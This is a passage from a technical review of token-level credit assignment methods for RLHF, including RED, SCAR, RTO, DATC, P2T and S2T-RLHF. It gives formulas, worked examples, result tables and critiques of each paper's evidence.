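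| Questions | Llama 3 8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Summaries | LLaMA 7B | 0.22 | 0.22 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Summaries | Llama 3 8B | 1.88 | 1.99 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 1.67 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

RED raised the reward score in all six cases, though only slightly for LLaMA summaries. When GPT-4 judged the responses, the margin of wins over losses grew clearly in only three cases. On questions with Llama 3, for example, wins rose from 38.0% to 44.5%, but losses also rose, from 25.5% to 31.5%. The results don't include any measure of variation between runs.

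ABC did worse than plain PPO on the question-answering task. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights do not capture what the reward model's score depends on.

To test how accurate the token rewards need to be, they also added random noise to each reward, as large as the normal variation among the rewards in the response, and adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total the same. RED still beat the single reward. The noise does not depend on the tokens chosen, so it leaves the expected update unchanged, as the earlier result on redistribution implies. But if rewards this inaccurate still help, the improvement may again come partly from the timing of the rewards.

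More effective optimisation can also worsen an imbalance between objectives. In one experiment, Li and colleagues combined a reward for helpfulness with a penalty for harm. They used RLOO, an algorithm that replaces the critic with the average score of other responses to the same prompt. RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of safe responses fell from 44.2% to 37.0%.

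### Shapley values

The Shapley values in SCAR average the change in score from adding a segment over every order in which the segments could be added. Cao and colleagues compute the credit of segment $i$ among $N$ segments as

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of the other segments and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score when blanks replace everything outside $S$. They set the value of the empty set to zero, so the credits add up to the full score.

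Take the review "The plot is far from dull", split before its last word. Suppose the opening scores 0.2 alone, "dull" scores −0.8 alone, and the whole sentence scores 1. There are two possible orders, so

$$\phi_{\text{opening}}=\tfrac12\big[(0.2-0)+(1+0.8)\big]=1,\qquad \phi_{\text{dull}}=\tfrac12\big[(-0.8-0)+(1-0.2)\big]=0.$$

Differences between prefix scores would give 0.2 to the opening and 0.8 to "dull".

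The prefix difference is closer to the signal needed to train the policy here. When the policy chose "dull", it had already written the opening, and the word raised the score by 0.8. The Shapley value cancels this gain against the drop in score "dull" would cause by itself, although the policy never had to choose "dull" without the opening. Shapley values divide credit fairly among the parts of a finished text, which is a different problem from evaluating each choice when the policy made it.

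An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of segments, which means more than a million scores for a response with 20 segments. Cao and colleagues need fewer because they group the segments and, when working within one group, treat each of the other groups as a single block. The number of scores then grows only with the square of the number of segments. Their segments are tokens, grammatical phrases or sentences, depending on the length of the response.

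They compared SCAR with the alternatives over five seeds. The table gives the average reward on test prompts, with standard deviations.

| Task | Policy | Single reward | Equal split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Dialogue | OpenLLaMA 7B | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

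Language-model judges preferred SCAR to the single-reward policy 61.2% of the time on summaries and 56.3% of the time on dialogue. They preferred SCAR to ABC 60.3% of the time on summaries and 54.9% of the time on dialogue.

Cao and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' code for both tasks but got the opposite result: the equal split scored higher than the single reward on film reviews and lower in dialogue. The two tables report slightly different measures, average reward during training and final reward on test prompts, but the reversal suggests that small differences in set-up matter a lot. The standard deviations of 0.00 are surprisingly small for separate training runs of a seven-billion-parameter model.

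At equal GPU time on the summarisation task, SCAR with phrases earned more reward than the other methods, while SCAR with tokens earned less than ABC. That comparison used one run per method. The claim of faster, steadier training also depends on the learning rate, since training with both ABC and SCAR collapsed at a high learning rate in later experiments by Chen and colleagues.

### Log-probability ratios from preference training

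In Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), the method of Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, a model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) supplies the token rewards for PPO:

$$r_t=\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

With $\beta_1=0.1$, a token that preference training made three times as likely gets a reward of 0.11, and one that it made half as likely gets −0.07. The policy also receives a small reward model's score at the last token, mainly to prevent very long or very short responses.

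This formula has a firmer theoretical basis than attention or Shapley values. For the policy $\pi^*$ that best trades off reward against a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r^*_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t),$$

where $r^*_t$ is the true token reward and $V^*(s)$ is the best achievable expected reward from $s$ onwards, minus the KL penalty. The right-hand side is the true reward plus a shaping reward with potential $V^*$. If DPO found $\pi^*$, its ratios would therefore measure how much each token improved the prospects of the response. In practice, DPO only approximates $\pi^*$ from a fixed set of comparisons. Even so, the ratio at each token depends only on the text up to that token, so this reward meets the condition for an unbiased redistribution.

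Zhong and colleagues also prove that token rewards can greatly reduce the number of responses a learner must try to find the best one. If a vocabulary has $n$ tokens and responses have $H$ tokens, a learner that receives only total rewards may have to try all $n^H$ responses. If the best response has probability of at least $n^{-\xi}$ under an ideal policy, exact token rewards reduce the number of attempts to at most $n^{\min(\xi+1,H)}$, because the learner can stop extending a partial response once it becomes too unlikely. With two possible tokens, three positions and $\xi=1$, the learner needs at most 4 attempts instead of 8. The proof assumes that the learner has the ideal policy's log-probabilities, which DPO can only estimate.

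The experiments used Llama 3 8B. In the first three rows of the table, the total reward is the same and only its placement changes. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length, and the Arena-Hard figures for style.

| Reward | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO reward at each token | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| DPO reward at the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| DPO reward at the end of the response | 21.09 | 13.1 |
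| DPO reward at each token, total subtracted at the end | 27.52 | 19.2 |
| Ordinary PPO, single reward | 19.47 | 16.2 |

The placement of rewards accounts for a gain of 5.9 points on AlpacaEval and 7.2 on Arena-Hard. In the fourth row, subtracting the DPO rewards at the end makes the total equal the small reward model's score, so the DPO rewards can affect only how credit is assigned to tokens. The results barely changed, which suggests that credit assignment matters far more here than any new information about overall quality.

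These are the clearest results of 2024 in favour of token rewards, but Zhong and colleagues don't report how much they vary between seeds. They also note that RTO can use a much smaller critic than usual, and a weak critic makes it harder to learn from a single late reward. RTO matched ordinary PPO's final AlpacaEval score with about an eighth of the data and kept improving with more, while PPO levelled off early. This is evidence that RTO learns faster, but not that its training is more stable.

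### Scoring the direction of each update

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO's shared advantage $A$ but increases its weight at positions where the update should raise the reward model's score. Its method, DATC, compares two directions at each position.

One is the direction of the policy update. For every token in the vocabulary, the policy computes a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_t$. To make the chosen token more likely, an update moves the logits along

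$$k_t=\nabla\log p_t(y_t)=\mathrm{onehot}(y_t)-p_t,$$

where $\mathrm{onehot}(y_t)$ is 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all others. With a negative $A$, GRPO moves them the opposite way.

The other direction comes from the reward model, which represents each input token by a vector called an embedding. A backward pass gives the gradient $f_t$ of the score with respect to the embedding at each position. Hu and colleagues score the actual text, but compute gradients as if each input were the average embedding under the policy's probabilities, a device known as a straight-through estimator. For a candidate token $b$ with embedding $W_b$, this gives

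$$C_t(b)=f_t\cdot\Big(W_b-\sum_c p_t(c)W_c\Big),\qquad g_t(b)=\frac{p_t(b)\,C_t(b)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale used to normalise rewards within the GRPO group. Moving the logits along $g_t$ should raise the score. The credit for the token is $d_t=g_t\cdot k_t$, which is positive if making the chosen token more likely should help.

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, the chosen one has probability 0.6, and choosing it instead of the other raises the estimated score by 1. With $\sigma=1$, the directions are $g_t=(0.24,-0.24)$ and $k_t=(0.4,-0.4)$, so $d_t=0.192$. If the chosen token had probability 0.99, $d_t$ would be only 0.0002. Tokens that the policy is almost certain to choose therefore get very little credit, positive or negative.

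DATC turns these credits into weights and applies them to the advantage:

$$A_t=A\,w_t,\qquad w_t=T\,\mathrm{softmax}_t\big(A\,d_t/\tau\big).$$

The weights average 1 over the $T$ tokens. The temperature $\tau$ controls how unequal they are, and DATC raises $\tau$ for each response until every weight lies between $1/4$ and 4. DATC also standardises the credits within each response before computing the weights, and fixes the weight of a few formatting tokens at 1.

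Unlike simpler reweighting, including $A$ inside the softmax gives a bad sentence both the least reinforcement in a good response and the largest penalty in a poor one. In the three-sentence example, where the second sentence is the bad one, suppose $A=0.6$ and $Ad_t/\tau$ is 1, −1 and 0 for tokens in the three sentences. Their advantages are then about 1.20, 0.16 and 0.44. If $A$ were −0.3, with the same credits and temperature, the advantages would be about −0.17, −0.46 and −0.28. DATC still cannot make the bad sentence less likely when the overall advantage is positive.

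Hu and colleagues prove that these weights give a predicted gain in reward at least as large as GRPO's. The proof uses a linear approximation of the reward model and treats the logits at each position as independent. In a real policy, all positions share parameters, so an update at one changes the others. They tested the prediction with real updates on 100 batches and found that the predicted advantage over GRPO had a correlation of 0.62 with an estimate that accounted for shared parameters. Both estimates use the same approximate gradient, so the test gives little evidence about the actual change in reward. The weights also depend on the finished response, so the expected policy update can be biased.

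### DATC in four settings

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 prompts, with eight responses to each. The "Base" models had only brief fine-tuning on example answers beforehand, and the "Instruct" models were the official instruction-tuned versions. The reward models had eight billion parameters. DATC and GRPO shared all other settings, including the learning rate. The DATC figures are means and standard deviations over three seeds, while the GRPO figures are given without standard deviations.

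| Model | Method | Reward-model score | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B Base | GRPO | 10.87 | 37.39 | 28.49 | 7.70 |
| | DATC | 13.35 ± 0.16 | 49.57 ± 1.12 | 39.31 ± 1.79 | 7.99 ± 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | GRPO | 13.75 | 72.80 | 73.60 | 8.36 |
| | DATC | 14.43 ± 0.09 | 73.66 ± 1.59 | 74.86 ± 1.43 | 8.41 ± 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | GRPO | 4.55 | 9.73 | 2.83 | 5.61 |
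| | DATC | 11.80 ± 0.39 | 12.58 ± 0.85 | 5.10 ± 0.48 | 5.78 ± 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GRPO | 19.61 | 21.61 | 8.41 | 7.13 |
| | DATC | 24.73 ± 1.04 | 27.08 ± 1.25 | 9.35 ± 0.63 | 7.45 ± 0.05 |

DATC is ahead on all four metrics in all four settings. With Qwen Base, the gains are far larger than the spread across DATC's seeds. With Qwen Instruct, the gains on the three judged benchmarks are smaller than that spread and could easily be due to chance.

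The AlpacaEval win rates are not corrected for length. But by the end of training, DATC's answers were shorter than GRPO's with both Base models (for Llama, 498 tokens against 605), so a bias towards long answers cannot explain the gains there. With Qwen Instruct, DATC's answers were longer, which makes its small gains even less certain.

Seven evaluators also compared anonymous answers from Qwen Base models trained with four methods, choosing the best answer to each of 120 held-out prompts. DATC won on 78 prompts, GRPO on 20, P2T (another gradient method) on 18 and RED on 4. This is unusually direct evidence that people prefer DATC's answers, but it covers only the setting where DATC's gains on automatic evaluation were largest.

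The evidence on stability is much weaker. Training rewards were higher with DATC in all four settings, but Hu and colleagues do not report KL drift or entropy. They also give no spread across seeds for GRPO, so readers cannot tell which method varies less. DATC used 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time than GRPO for the same number of responses, so the two methods were compared at nearly equal compute.

### Testing the match between weights and positions

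Unequal weights could affect training even if they were assigned to the wrong tokens, for example by making updates larger at a few tokens. To rule this out, Hu and colleagues shuffled DATC's weights among the tokens of each response, which keeps the same set of weights but breaks their link to the credits. They also compared other credit methods, all on Qwen3-14B Base.

| Method | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench | Reward-model score |
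|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.00 | 3.15 | 6.53 | 3.75 |
| GRPO | 37.39 | 28.49 | 7.70 | 10.87 |
| DATC | 49.57 | 39.31 | 7.99 | 13.35 |
| DATC, shuffled weights | 32.62 | 26.99 | 7.51 | 10.73 |
| DATC, direction removed | 1.53 | 1.23 | 2.71 | −4.02 |
| DATC, largest weight 2 | 41.49 | 34.49 | 7.77 | 12.89 |
| DATC, largest weight 8 | 45.96 | 37.63 | 7.98 | 12.91 |
| P2T | 36.40 | 29.68 | 7.66 | 10.96 |
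| RED | 13.21 | 22.30 | 6.93 | 6.14 |

With shuffled weights, the policy did slightly worse than GRPO on every metric, so the whole gain depends on giving large weights to the right tokens. Shuffling preserves the overall size of the weights, so the gain is unlikely to come from a more convenient learning rate. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled MRTPO's weights, they found that most of its gain also depended on which tokens got the large weights.

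RED did much worse than GRPO here, although it beat PPO in the paper that introduced it. GRPO has no critic to correct poor intermediate scores, and ordinary reward models are little better than chance at scoring unfinished responses. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar failure when they used a whole-response reward model to produce sentence rewards.

Removing direction has the largest effect, but the result is also the hardest to interpret. In that version, $d_t$ is the product of the lengths of $g_t$ and $k_t$, which is never negative. In a good response, tokens with a large product get the most reinforcement. In a poor one, the factor $A$ reverses the order, so the tokens that affect the score least get the largest penalties. The collapse shows that this combination is harmful, but a method could still use size alone if it gave influential tokens large penalties in poor responses.

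### Two other uses of gradients

P2T, the method of Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, uses size in that way. It estimates how the score would change if a meaningless padding token with embedding $e_\varnothing$ replaced a given token with embedding $e_t$:

$$I_t\approx\nabla_{e_t}R\cdot(e_t-e_\varnothing).$$

The experiments cover mathematical reasoning, where a process reward model scores each step. If step $s$ has score $R_s$, each token in it gets $R_s(1+\eta w_t)$, where $w_t$ is the token's share of the step's total $|I_t|$. The method adds this reward to the GRPO advantage, so the most influential tokens get the largest rewards in good steps and the largest penalties in bad ones.

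For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on seven tests rose from 48.0% with GRPO to 50.6% with step scores and 53.8% with P2T. Using the sign of $I_t$ as well reduced accuracy to 52.6%. Wu and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached GRPO's best accuracy in a quarter to a third of the steps GRPO needed.

The 3.2-point gain over step scores is surprising because the rewards change so little. In a 50-token step with the chosen setting of $\eta=0.5$, the average token's reward changes by 1%, and a token with a fifth of the total influence gets 10% more. Values of $\eta$ from 0.25 to 1 all gave results between 53.2% and 53.8%. No spread between training runs is reported for these results. P2T was about level with GRPO in the comparison by Hu and colleagues.

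*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients from a language-model judge, a frozen copy of the starting policy that decides whether a response meets a written criterion. For each token, the method multiplies the gradient of the verdict's log-probability by the token's embedding, then uses a softmax to turn the results into shares of the reward. The shares are always positive, so even a token that counted against a favourable verdict gets some reward.

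On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the method scored 44.5 with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, compared with 39.5 for GRPO, and 51.1 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 47.8. It reached GRPO's score in a little over half the steps. Zhang and colleagues also tried using only the size of the gradient, and report that this clearly beats GRPO as well. But the "GRPO" figures in that comparison are identical to those of the untrained model in their main results. Size alone does about as well as the actual GRPO results, averaging 41.3 or 41.9 over four tests, depending on how they measure size, compared with 41.7 for GRPO and 44.6 for the full method.

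### Credit for the score and credit for quality

A method that accurately explains a reward-model score can still reward the wrong words. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to text with a confident tone. It may score "The treaty was certainly signed in 1919" above the same sentence without "certainly", even if the date is wrong. The method would accurately credit "certainly" for the higher score, and training would then teach the policy to sound confident.

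The methods also differ in how faithfully they explain the score. Attention weights show which tokens the final layer drew on, but not whether those tokens raised or lowered the score. Earlier layers have already moved information between tokens, so a token with a high weight may carry information from other tokens. In an example from Cao and colleagues, ABC puts much of the credit on the final full stop and almost none on important words earlier in the review.

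Shapley values measure changes in the score directly, but the reward model has to score text full of blanks, which was not in its training data. Gradients don't require unnatural text, but they measure the effect of only very small changes to an embedding. Replacing a wrong date with the right one is a large change, so the gradient at the wrong date may predict its effect poorly. The choice of reference also affects accuracy, which fell from 53.8% to 50.3% with P2T when Wu and colleagues replaced the padding token with the end-of-reply token.

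RTO gets its token rewards from DPO rather than by explaining an existing score, but they have a similar limit. DPO learns from comparisons of whole responses, so a trait that people tend to prefer, such as length, can raise the rewards of tokens that don't improve accuracy.

Assigning tokens credit for the reward-model score still often improves final preference results. Human voters favoured DATC, and RTO gained on AlpacaEval, which would be hard to explain if the credits were unrelated to quality. But a large gain in the score can come with only a small gain in preference. With Llama Base, DATC raised the score from 4.55 to 11.80, while its AlpacaEval win rate rose by less than three points.

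A more direct test would compare token credits with human error labels, such as those Wu and colleagues collected in 2023. Hu and colleagues instead show four excerpts from training. In one, the policy corrects "the Greek Empire" to "more accurately, Ancient Greece", and DATC gives "accurately" a very high weight. They present this as credit for more precise terminology, but a reward model that scored responses higher just for containing the word "accurately" could produce the same weight.

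## How S2T-RLHF divides a score among sentences and then tokens

Most methods that distribute a reward-model score divide it directly among the response's tokens. Chen and colleagues argue that this is too fine. Their method, S2T-RLHF (for "sentence-to-token"), first divides the score among sentences, then lets the shares of tokens within a sentence differ by a limited amount. It needs no new labels and leaves the reward model unchanged.

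### The case for the sentence

Chen and colleagues think annotators compare whole responses by asking questions such as whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate. These questions concern sentences or similar units, and a single token rarely means enough to be right or wrong. They argue that a method that derives token rewards from one noisy score must therefore add detail that the comparisons do not contain, and may pick up quirks of the reward model instead. They write that the usual preference for finer credit "conflates precision with stability". Yin and colleagues had already suggested that treating each token as an action "may be oversubtle".

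Chen and colleagues want to divide the score fairly among sentences, so that one high-scoring sentence does not crowd out others that the answer needs. Within a sentence, they want each token's share to reflect its importance, because a name, a number or a "not" can matter far more than a "the". They recommend S2T-RLHF for open-ended writing and suggest that checks on individual steps may suit proofs and code better.

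This reasoning does not favour sentences in particular, because the data compare whole responses, and dividing a score among sentences also adds detail that the comparisons lack. The case for sentences therefore depends on experiments, and their results conflict. Yin and colleagues got better results with segments of a few words than with sentences, and Zhong and colleagues got better results from rewards at each token than at the end of each sentence. In contrast, *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for agents trained to act in text-based environments, giving credit to whole actions instead of single tokens improved performance and reduced the variation between seeds. But the environment responds to complete actions, so an action is a more natural unit there than a sentence is in an essay.

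### Measuring a sentence's influence

The first stage deletes words and watches the score. For each sentence, S2T-RLHF makes up to three copies of the response, each with one word missing from that sentence. If the text-analysis tool spaCy is available, the missing word is always a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. For copy $k$ of sentence $i$, the method records the change in the score and the change in the sentence's embedding $z_i$, a vector that the language model computes to represent it:

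$$\Delta R_{i,k}=R(y)-R(y^{(i,k)}),\qquad \delta_{i,k}=z_i-z_i^{(k)}.$$

Ridge regression then finds an influence vector $v_i$ that predicts the first change from the second:

$$v_i=\arg\min_v\sum_k\big(\Delta R_{i,k}-v\cdot\delta_{i,k}\big)^2+\kappa\lVert v\rVert^2,\qquad \kappa=0.001.$$

Each copy is a complete response apart from one word, so the reward model never scores half-finished text, an advantage over prefix scores. But a sentence with a word missing is often ungrammatical, and the change in score mixes the word's contribution with the effect of the broken grammar. *reWordBench* (2025) found that leading reward models can change their scores drastically, and even reverse a preference, when a few words change without altering the meaning. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), the benchmark's tests include deleting a random word, as an example of everyday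 noise. S2T-RLHF uses the score change from much the same edit as its signal.

With spaCy, the method also never deletes numbers or words such as "if" and "or", although Chen and colleagues list numerical values and logical operators among the tokens that matter most. Deleting the only word in a one-word sentence would leave no valid copy, so the method sets the sentence's influence vector to zero. An opening "No." therefore gets almost no share of the score, even if it answers the question.

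Three observations are too few to determine the influence vector. The token network in the second stage takes vectors of 3,584 numbers as input. If the sentence embeddings are the same size, the regression has 3,584 unknowns and at most three equations. The penalty $\kappa$ selects one solution, a combination of the three observed embedding changes. This solution contains no information about other ways the sentence might have differed, such as giving the right date instead of a wrong one.

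The length of the vector is also sensitive to noise. With a single deletion, the solution is $v=\Delta R\,\delta/(\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\kappa)$. If the score changes by 0.3 and the embedding moves a distance of 1, $v$ has a length of 0.3. If the embedding moves only 0.1, the length is 2.7, so a small error in the score can produce a large influence.

### From influence to shares

The method next treats the sentences as parties bargaining over the score. It puts the products $v_i\cdot v_j$ into a matrix $M$ and looks for a vector $\beta$ of positive numbers (unrelated to the KL coefficient) that satisfies

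$$M\beta=\frac1\beta,\qquad u=M\beta,\qquad \omega_i=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

The reciprocal applies to each element separately. Sentence $i$ has utility $u_i$ and receives a share $\omega_i$ of the score. A solver starts from a positive $\beta$ and repeatedly averages it with $1/(M\beta)$, for at most 100 rounds. It replaces any element of $M\beta$ that is zero or negative with a tiny positive number.

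Suppose a response has two sentences with orthogonal influence vectors of lengths 1 and 3. Then $M$ has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The solution is $\beta=(1,\tfrac13)$, because $M\beta$ and $1/\beta$ both equal $(1,3)$. The utilities are 1 and 3, so the sentences get 25% and 75% of the score. Whenever the vectors are orthogonal, each utility is the length of the sentence's vector.

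The condition on $\beta$ comes from *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022), which used it to train one model on several tasks. Each task has a gradient $g_i$, and the bargain is the update $\Delta$ of limited length that maximises $\sum_i\log(g_i\cdot\Delta)$. Chen and colleagues state a similar objective, $\sum_i\log u_i$, but without the limit, so it has no maximum because doubling $\beta$ always increases it. The condition still makes sense, and they prove that it has a positive solution if the influence vectors are linearly independent.

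Chen and colleagues chose this kind of bargaining partly because it is scale-invariant. In the work of Navon and colleagues, the direction of the joint update is scale-invariant, so no task can dominate it merely by having a large gradient. S2T-RLHF discards that direction and keeps the utilities, which depend on scale. Tripling the length of one sentence's influence vector triples its utility, whatever the angles between the vectors. Influential sentences therefore get the largest shares, which is hard to reconcile with the stated aim of fairness.

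The angles affect the shares only when there are three or more sentences. If three vectors have length 1, with two pointing the same way and the third at right angles to them, the utilities are $\sqrt2$, $\sqrt2$ and 1, and the shares are 37%, 37% and 26%. The two sentences that affect the score in the same way each get a larger share than the one that affects it differently. The vectors are estimated from three deletions in thousands of dimensions, so many pairs may be close to right angles, and the shares would then depend almost entirely on the vectors' lengths.

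The length of an influence vector also doesn't show whether a sentence helps or harms. If deleting words from a sentence raises the score instead of lowering it, the vector points the other way but is just as long. In the earlier three-sentence example, the contributions were +2, −1.5 and +0.5. If the vectors were orthogonal and their lengths matched the sizes of these contributions, the shares would be 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. The tokens in the harmful second sentence would then have 1.125 times the average weight. In a response with an advantage of 0.6, those tokens would have an advantage of 0.675 before any clipping, so training would reinforce the sentence slightly more than with a single score.

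### Weights for the tokens

In the second stage, a small network reads the hidden state of each token and gives it a positive number $\alpha_{s,t}$. The token's share of its sentence is

$$c_{s,t}=\frac{\alpha_{s,t}}{\sum_k\alpha_{s,k}}.$$

These shares are the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about how to divide a whole into parts. Larger values of $\alpha$ indicate more certainty about the division, but the mean depends only on the ratios between the values. For example, values of 1 and 3 give the same 25/75 split as 10 and 30. The method uses only the mean, so the distribution's uncertainty doesn't affect the weights.

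Chen and colleagues train the network without token labels, jointly with the policy, on the loss $-A_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, where $A_t$ includes the network's weights. The network can therefore reduce the loss by giving more weight to probable tokens when the advantage is positive, or to improbable tokens when it is negative, without learning which tokens earned the reward. For example, suppose a response with an advantage of 1 has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Equal weights of 1 give a total loss of 2.41. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 reduce it to 1.31, although the policy has not improved.

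PPO's actual loss uses probability ratios, which all equal 1 at the first update. If the weights also have a fixed average, changing them doesn't affect the loss at that update, so the network gets no training signal from it. *TIDE* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reweighting method but avoids the shortcut. It calculates the weights from the policy's entropy and its distance from the reference model, and treats them as constants when computing the gradient.

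### The advantage that PPO uses

These shares serve only to reweight a single advantage $A$. In a response of $T$ tokens, a token's weight relative to the average is $\tilde w_t=T\omega_s c_{s,t}$, and PPO uses

$$A_t=A\big[(1-\mu)+\mu\,\mathrm{clip}(\tilde w_t)\big].$$

The clip keeps the weight within a fixed range, and $\mu$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the result can depart from the ordinary advantage. Chen and colleagues don't report the range or the value of $\mu$. The example below assumes a range of 0.5 to 1.5 and $\mu=0.5$.

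Suppose the two sentences with shares of 25% and 75% have two tokens each. The network splits the first sentence's share 25/75 between its tokens and the second's 50/50. The table also gives the return-to-go that each token would have if a score of 1 were divided into rewards according to these shares.

| Token | Share of the score | Return-to-go | Weight $\tilde w_t$ | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
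| Sentence 1, first | 6.25% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Sentence 1, second | 18.75% | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Sentence 2, first | 37.5% | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Sentence 2, second | 37.5% | 0.375 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

If $A=0.6$, the token advantages are 0.45, 0.525, 0.75 and 0.75. If $A=-0.3$, they are about −0.23, −0.26, −0.38 and −0.38. Every token's advantage has the same sign as $A$, so in a poor response the tokens with the most credit get the largest penalties.

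Other reweighting methods correct for this. Yang and colleagues' method, much like DATC, reverses the order of the weights depending on the sign of the advantage. Zhang and colleagues switch to a different token score when the advantage is negative. S2T-RLHF makes no such correction. An influential sentence may deserve a large penalty if it lowered the score, but its share does not reliably show whether it did.

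Without clipping, the multipliers would average exactly 1. In the example, clipping raises the smallest weight from 0.25 to 0.5, which brings the average multiplier to 1.03. Clipping can also lower the average, and by a larger amount. If one token in ten has a weight of 5.5 and the rest have 0.5, the same settings give an average multiplier of 0.8. This shrinks the average advantage by a fifth, much as a lower learning rate would shrink the update, and could make training look steadier for reasons unrelated to credit assignment.

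Yang and colleagues limit the weights and keep their average at 1. They turn their action scores into numbers $q_t$ between −1 and 1 and set each weight to $1+\eta(q_t-\bar q)$, where $\bar q$ is the average of the $q_t$ and $\eta$ limits the spread. They acknowledge that the direction of the update can still change.

Sentence length also affects token weights. If a 5-token sentence and a 20-token sentence each get half the score, their tokens have average weights of 2.5 and 0.625. Chen and colleagues do this deliberately to keep long sentences from dominating merely because they have more tokens. Clipping the weights at 1.5 would undo part of this correction. If each sentence's share were instead proportional to its length and split evenly among its tokens, every weight would be 1 and the method would reduce to ordinary PPO.

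### Does the method separate the advantages?

Chen and colleagues argue that their method reduces three problems they see in giving a single score at the end of a response: advantages that share a sign, high variance at early tokens, and larger gradients for longer responses. Their analysis of how decomposition helps mainly concerns returns-to-go from a divided reward, but PPO receives the multipliers, which can rank tokens in the opposite order. In the table, the first token has the highest return-to-go and the lowest multiplier.

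Contrary to the paper's first claim, dividing the reward does not by itself give the advantages different signs. All the shares are positive, so every part of the score has the same sign as the total, and so does every return-to-go. If the critic's predictions are negligible, as the paper's argument assumes, the advantages also have that sign. The multipliers cannot change a sign either, so differences in sign can come only from the critic, as in the earlier example where a good critic gave the harmful second sentence an advantage of −1. If $A$ is one number for the whole response, as the formula suggests, S2T-RLHF loses even the differences in sign that such a critic would provide.

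Critics do fail, though not necessarily in the way the argument assumes. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied PPO on long solutions to mathematics problems. Developers often initialise the critic from the reward model, which tends to give unfinished text low scores. The critic's predicted value then rises as the text nears completion. This makes the advantages of early tokens too high, and the policy learns to write shorter answers.

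Yuan and colleagues corrected a biased critic without dividing the reward. They first trained the critic on responses from a fixed policy. They also set $\lambda=1$ when computing its training targets, so that the final reward reached early tokens at full strength. Together these changes raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 5.6 to 49.0.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether PPO's critic could predict if the chance of success rose or fell between several points in a solution. They estimated these changes by sampling many continuations from each point. The critic predicted the direction correctly 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint they evaluated and 45.9% at the last, no better than guessing. This supports the broader complaint that PPO assigns credit poorly within a response, at least in mathematics. It does not show that the critic's predictions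 are small, since a critic can be roughly right about the chance of success and still miss which steps changed it.

This solution also changes only the critic, which now adds up one output per token to get the log-odds of success. The change raised average mathematics scores by 7.0 points for one model and 8.4 for another. In a test with a fixed policy, the share of correctly predicted directions rose only from 50.7% to 52.7%, so the critic remained a weak guide to individual steps.

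### Variance and response length

The second argument concerns the variance of early tokens' advantages. When $\gamma=1$, the reward term in the variance bound is the same at every position, and the first token's return-to-go is the full score however the method divides it. When $\gamma<1$, the reward term, $\gamma^{2(T-t)}\mathrm{Var}(R)$, is smallest for the earliest tokens, which is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues claim.

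The multipliers are more likely to increase variance than to reduce it. If the gradients at different tokens are equally large and uncorrelated, the expected squared size of the update is proportional to the sum of the squared multipliers. For a fixed average, that sum is smallest when the multipliers are all equal. In the example, the squared weights average 1.28 before clipping and mixing, and the squared multipliers average 1.11 afterwards, compared with 1 for ordinary PPO. Unequal weights could reduce the variance if they were larger for tokens with less noisy gradients, but neither stage measures that noise.

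Chen and colleagues prove that clipping bounds each token's advantage. With the illustrative settings, it cannot exceed 1.25 times the size of the original advantage. This bound makes S2T-RLHF safer than token weights with no limit, but it does not make the updates less noisy than those from a single score.

Good evidence supports the third argument's premise that longer responses produce noisier gradients. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) generated 128 responses to one mathematics question with a seven-billion-parameter model. The squared distance between a response's gradient and the average gradient grew roughly in proportion to the response's length. They attribute this to each extra token adding its own noise, which would happen whether or not the advantages shared a sign.

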